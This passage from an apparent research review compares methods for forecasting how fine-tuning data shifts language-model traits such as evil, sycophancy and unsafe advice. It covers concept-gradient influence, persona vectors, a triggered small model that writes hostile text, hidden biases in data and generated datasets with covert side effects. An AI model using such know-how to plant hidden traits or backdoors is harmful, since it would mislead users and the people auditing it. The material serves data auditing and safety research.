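where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $L_i$ is the loss on the example. For a single matrix, this becomes

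$$\Delta s \approx -\eta\,(g\cdot\delta_i)(x_i\cdot x'),$$

with the same symbols as before: $\delta_i$ and $x_i$ are the example's error vector and input, $x'$ is the new prompt's input, and $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the matrix's output.

This tracks the weights more closely than a projection because $\delta_i$ and $x_i$ are the two quantities that make up the weight update. The vector filter uses neither. Suppose the concept is read directly after the matrix, with $v = g = (1,\,0)$, and compare two training examples:

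- A villain's speech has the activation $(3,\,1)$, but the model already predicts it perfectly, so its error vector is zero. The vector filter gives it a score of 3, although training on it changes nothing.
- A flawed maths solution has the activation $(0.2,\,4)$, the error vector $(-0.5,\,0.1)$ and the input $(1,\,0)$. The vector filter gives it only 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step on it raises the concept score by 0.20 for a new prompt with the input $(0.8,\,0.6)$, and by nothing for one with the input $(0,\,1)$.

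The projection difference would fix the first case, since the model's own answer would have about the same activation as the speech. It still doesn't account for which new prompts the update will affect.

*Concept Influence* shows which approximations lead from the gradient to the projections. The full method also multiplies by the inverse Hessian, a matrix that describes how the training loss curves, to estimate the effect of an example on a complete training run instead of a single step. Dropping the Hessian gives the formula above. Ignoring how the weights connect the training example to the test prompt leaves

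$$-v\cdot\nabla_a L_i,$$

the rate at which the loss falls as the activation moves along $v$. In the case of one matrix, this step drops exactly the overlap $x_i\cdot x'$. The next step replaces $-\nabla_a L_i$ with the difference between the activations for the training answer and the model's own answer, which gives the projection difference. This is the least secure step, because the change that would make a training answer more likely need not point toward the activations that the answer itself produces. Leaving out the model's own answer then gives the vector filter.

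Some evidence suggests that the intermediate quantity, $-v\cdot\nabla_a L_i$, affects what a model learns. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) measured it along a persona vector for "evil". A positive value means gradient descent would push activations toward the trait. Adding the persona vector to the activations during training turned a positive value negative, and experiments that manipulated the gradient changed how much of the trait the model acquired. These results support forecasting only which way a given training step pushes activations along a chosen direction.

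The overlap that the projections ignore also appears in theory. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives how SFT changes a model's preference for aligned over misaligned answers. The change depends on how strongly the training data favours aligned answers, weighted by a kernel that describes how training on one token affects the prediction of another. The derivation assumes that the kernel's relative structure stays roughly constant during training.

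The gradient method takes the most computing time. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference took 142 seconds, and the full gradient method took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian. At those rates, a million examples would take about 16 hours with the vector filter and nearly two weeks with the full gradient method.

### Finding the examples responsible for a trait

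*Concept Influence* compared the three scores with ordinary influence functions, which use the gradient of the loss on a specific answer instead of a concept score. The experiments tested two traits, evil and sycophancy, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the four training sets was half sound and half flawed, and the flawed halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and maths solutions with mistakes, respectively.

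The researchers ranked the training examples with each method, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained the model and had another language model rate its answers for the trait. For evil in Qwen, the concept gradient worked best on all four datasets. When the training text resembled the trait, as medical advice and opinions did, the projections came close and beat ordinary influence functions. On the maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. This fits the formula, since a wrong sum doesn't look evil even if learning to write it has a bad effect.

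The ranking was less clear elsewhere. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. Llama did not become misaligned after training on insecure code, so the methods could not be compared in that case.

Training only on the top 10–20% of examples sometimes made Qwen more evil than training on the whole set. For the insecure-code data, its evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on everything and roughly ten times that after training on only the selected examples.

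The clearest figure for accuracy comes from a model with 33 million parameters, trained to write hostile text after a trigger. Features that had appeared during this training were used to identify the training examples responsible for the behaviour, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.946, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. This is good performance, but the behaviour was crude and the model was very small.

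On real data, the vector filter did best, though it needed the least compute. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the OpenAssistant conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on just the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but the evil score rose only to 0.8.

The gradient method measured its concept score on answers from the already fine-tuned model, so its results are not strictly forecasts. The two projections need only the base model. In both cases, the retraining experiments measured the trait score of the model's answers rather than the movement of its activations along $v$, so they support predictions of behaviour.

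Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used a one-step gradient to create data with a chosen effect, rather than to predict the effect of existing data. They trained a generator to rewrite ordinary training answers, and rewarded each example by how much a training step on it would favour answers that show a target behaviour over neutral ones. This was one of four methods used to build a collection of 6,575 datasets with side effects that are hard to foresee. The method worked consistently across behaviours, so the one-step gradient must contain some usable information about complete fine-tunes, at least short ones on about 150 examples.

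### Forecasting from the text alone

A method that needs activations or gradients should do better than simply reading the data. In a test by Ye and colleagues on 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers identified a side effect in 63% of trials and a frontier language model did so in 86%, where guessing would give 50%.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave forecasters the harder task of predicting whether a given dataset would significantly increase a given failure, such as deception, in a given model. Frontier models prompted directly had AUCs of only 0.48 to 0.65. It may be easier to tell which behaviour a dataset encourages than whether it will significantly change a particular model.

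A combined system reached 0.801 on five models more capable than any it had learned from. It uses a language model's ratings of how coherently and how broadly the data encourages misbehaviour, along with how common the failure is in general and how prone the target model was to it before training. The system forecasts only behaviour, which Chen and colleagues measured with multiple-choice questions. Filtering data with the system's signals often helped on those questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

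Nobody has compared this system directly with the gradient method, so a good forecast from activations is not yet evidence that activations were needed.

### Trait rates follow a shared line

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, forecast behaviour from behaviour. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the trait appeared there and in other domains. They then applied the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts a rate into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes 2.05. The transformed rates lay close to a line:

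$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

When training covered all layers, models of different families and sizes fell on roughly the same line for each pair of domains. The fit had an $R^2$ of at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs in the main comparison. Changing the learning rate, the LoRA rank or the weight decay mostly moved a model along the line. Weakening training through these settings therefore reduces misbehaviour elsewhere mainly because the model learns less of the trait in the training domain.

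The slope $\beta$ depended on which layers were trained. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself repairs, it was 0.63 when only the bottom three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the top three were. If the rate of unsafe medical advice rose from 50% to 98%, a rate for repairs that started at 10% would rise to about 50% with the steeper slope and about 30% with the shallower one.

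For unsafe advice, training the top layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of domains. When runs had nearly equal rates of at least 50% in the training domain, training the top layers also gave a lower rate in other domains in 94% of comparisons, with a median gap of 28 percentage points. Sycophancy was an exception, spreading almost completely whichever layers were trained.

The line is less reliable for a new model. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it on four models and predicted the fifth, the median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice, with typical errors of about 10 percentage points. The method also needs the trait rate in the training domain, which an auditor can measure only after fine-tuning. Given that rate, the method can save the auditor from testing every other domain.

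### Is a fine-tune the same as adding one vector?

The formula for a training step implies that an update to one matrix adds the same vector to the activations for every prompt only if the overlaps $x_i\cdot x'$ with the training inputs are the same for every prompt. Forecasting would be much easier if fine-tuning did add a single vector, because that vector would determine the change for every prompt.

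Mukherjee and colleagues tested the idea indirectly by steering Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They took a version fine-tuned on unsafe medical advice and computed the difference between its mean activations for unsafe and safe answers. They then added this vector to one layer of the original model at a time, at varying strengths. If training a layer had the same effect as adding the vector there, steering should have reproduced the slopes from fine-tuning, which fell steadily with depth.

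Steering produced the most unsafe answers at middle layers and very few at early or late ones, and the steering slopes showed no consistent trend with depth. So the layer at which a vector best triggers a behaviour doesn't predict how widely the behaviour will spread if training changes that layer.

This is good evidence against using one mean difference as a stand-in for any fine-tune with the same behaviour, but weaker evidence against the general idea. The vector came from a model with changes in every layer, and a vector fitted to each partly trained model might have worked better. The steering slopes were also noisy where steering had little effect, and the comparison covers only one model and one trait. A closer test would add each partly trained model's average activation shift to the original model.

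In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast a fine-tuned model's behaviour with a single vector computed before training. They averaged the base model's activations over the training examples, added a multiple of this average at every layer, and asked the model questions such as what its favourite animal was. The training data contained hidden biases but never mentioned the favoured animal, place or person. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the favoured one, in percent.

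| Bias in the data | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

Two forecasts are close, one is far too low and one is in the wrong direction. Even the close ones look more accurate than they should, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best result. In a separate safety test, they forecast more unsafe answers after training on harmless instructions than after training on code, but training on code led to more. The method took 18% to 27% as much computing time as fine-tuning this model.

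A single vector other than the average activation might have avoided these misses. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) studied student models that pick up a trait from number sequences written by a teacher model with that trait. Fine-tuning moved the student's activations along one direction that closely aligned with the teacher's vector for the trait, so the teacher's vector predicted the direction of the change. When a neutral teacher wrote the sequences, the alignment stayed at about 0.1. But the data came from a teacher whose behaviour a single vector could largely capture, which is not typical of training data.

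### Which features will shift

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* comes closest to forecasting the whole activation change. It relies on the observation that a model often behaves similarly whether it trains on examples or sees them in its prompt. Before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers put two worked maths solutions into its prompt and recorded which sparse-autoencoder features changed most. They then fine-tuned the model on the same kind of solutions. The forecast included 57 of the 100 features that shifted most. The overlap was 62 for a coding dataset and 57 for health dialogues. It was much lower when the researchers used raw activation coordinates instead of features.

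Two random sets of 100 among the autoencoder's 28,672 features would share fewer than one feature on average. That baseline is too easy to beat, though, because some features may vary a lot under almost any change. Solutions from an unrelated task would be a better control.

The researchers also used the forecast features to predict how much fine-tuning on maths would change accuracy in different subjects of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. For each subject, they measured how much these features changed when the prompt included worked examples from that subject. This score had correlations of 0.77 to 0.81 with the actual accuracy changes in three models. A simpler score, based on how active the features were, had correlations of 0.60 to 0.90. The similarity between a subject's activations and those for the training data had a correlation of only 0.11 in Qwen.

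These correlations are probably too high, because the researchers evaluated the score only on the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, not on all 14. The score also predicts only the size of a change, so it can't distinguish a fine-tune that helps from one that harms. This mattered little here because accuracy fell in nearly every subject. For reinforcement learning, the forecast identified far fewer of the features that shifted, and the correlation with accuracy was low. The correlation was strong when the researchers used the features that had actually shifted, so the difficulty is finding those features beforehand.

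Even for SFT, the method forecasts only part of the activation change. In the maths experiment, the 100 features that shifted most accounted for 25% of the total change, and the forecast missed 43 of them. The method also ranks features by their squared change, which discards the sign. An auditor could use it to learn that features related to harm are likely to shift, but not whether an old probe's scores will rise or fall.
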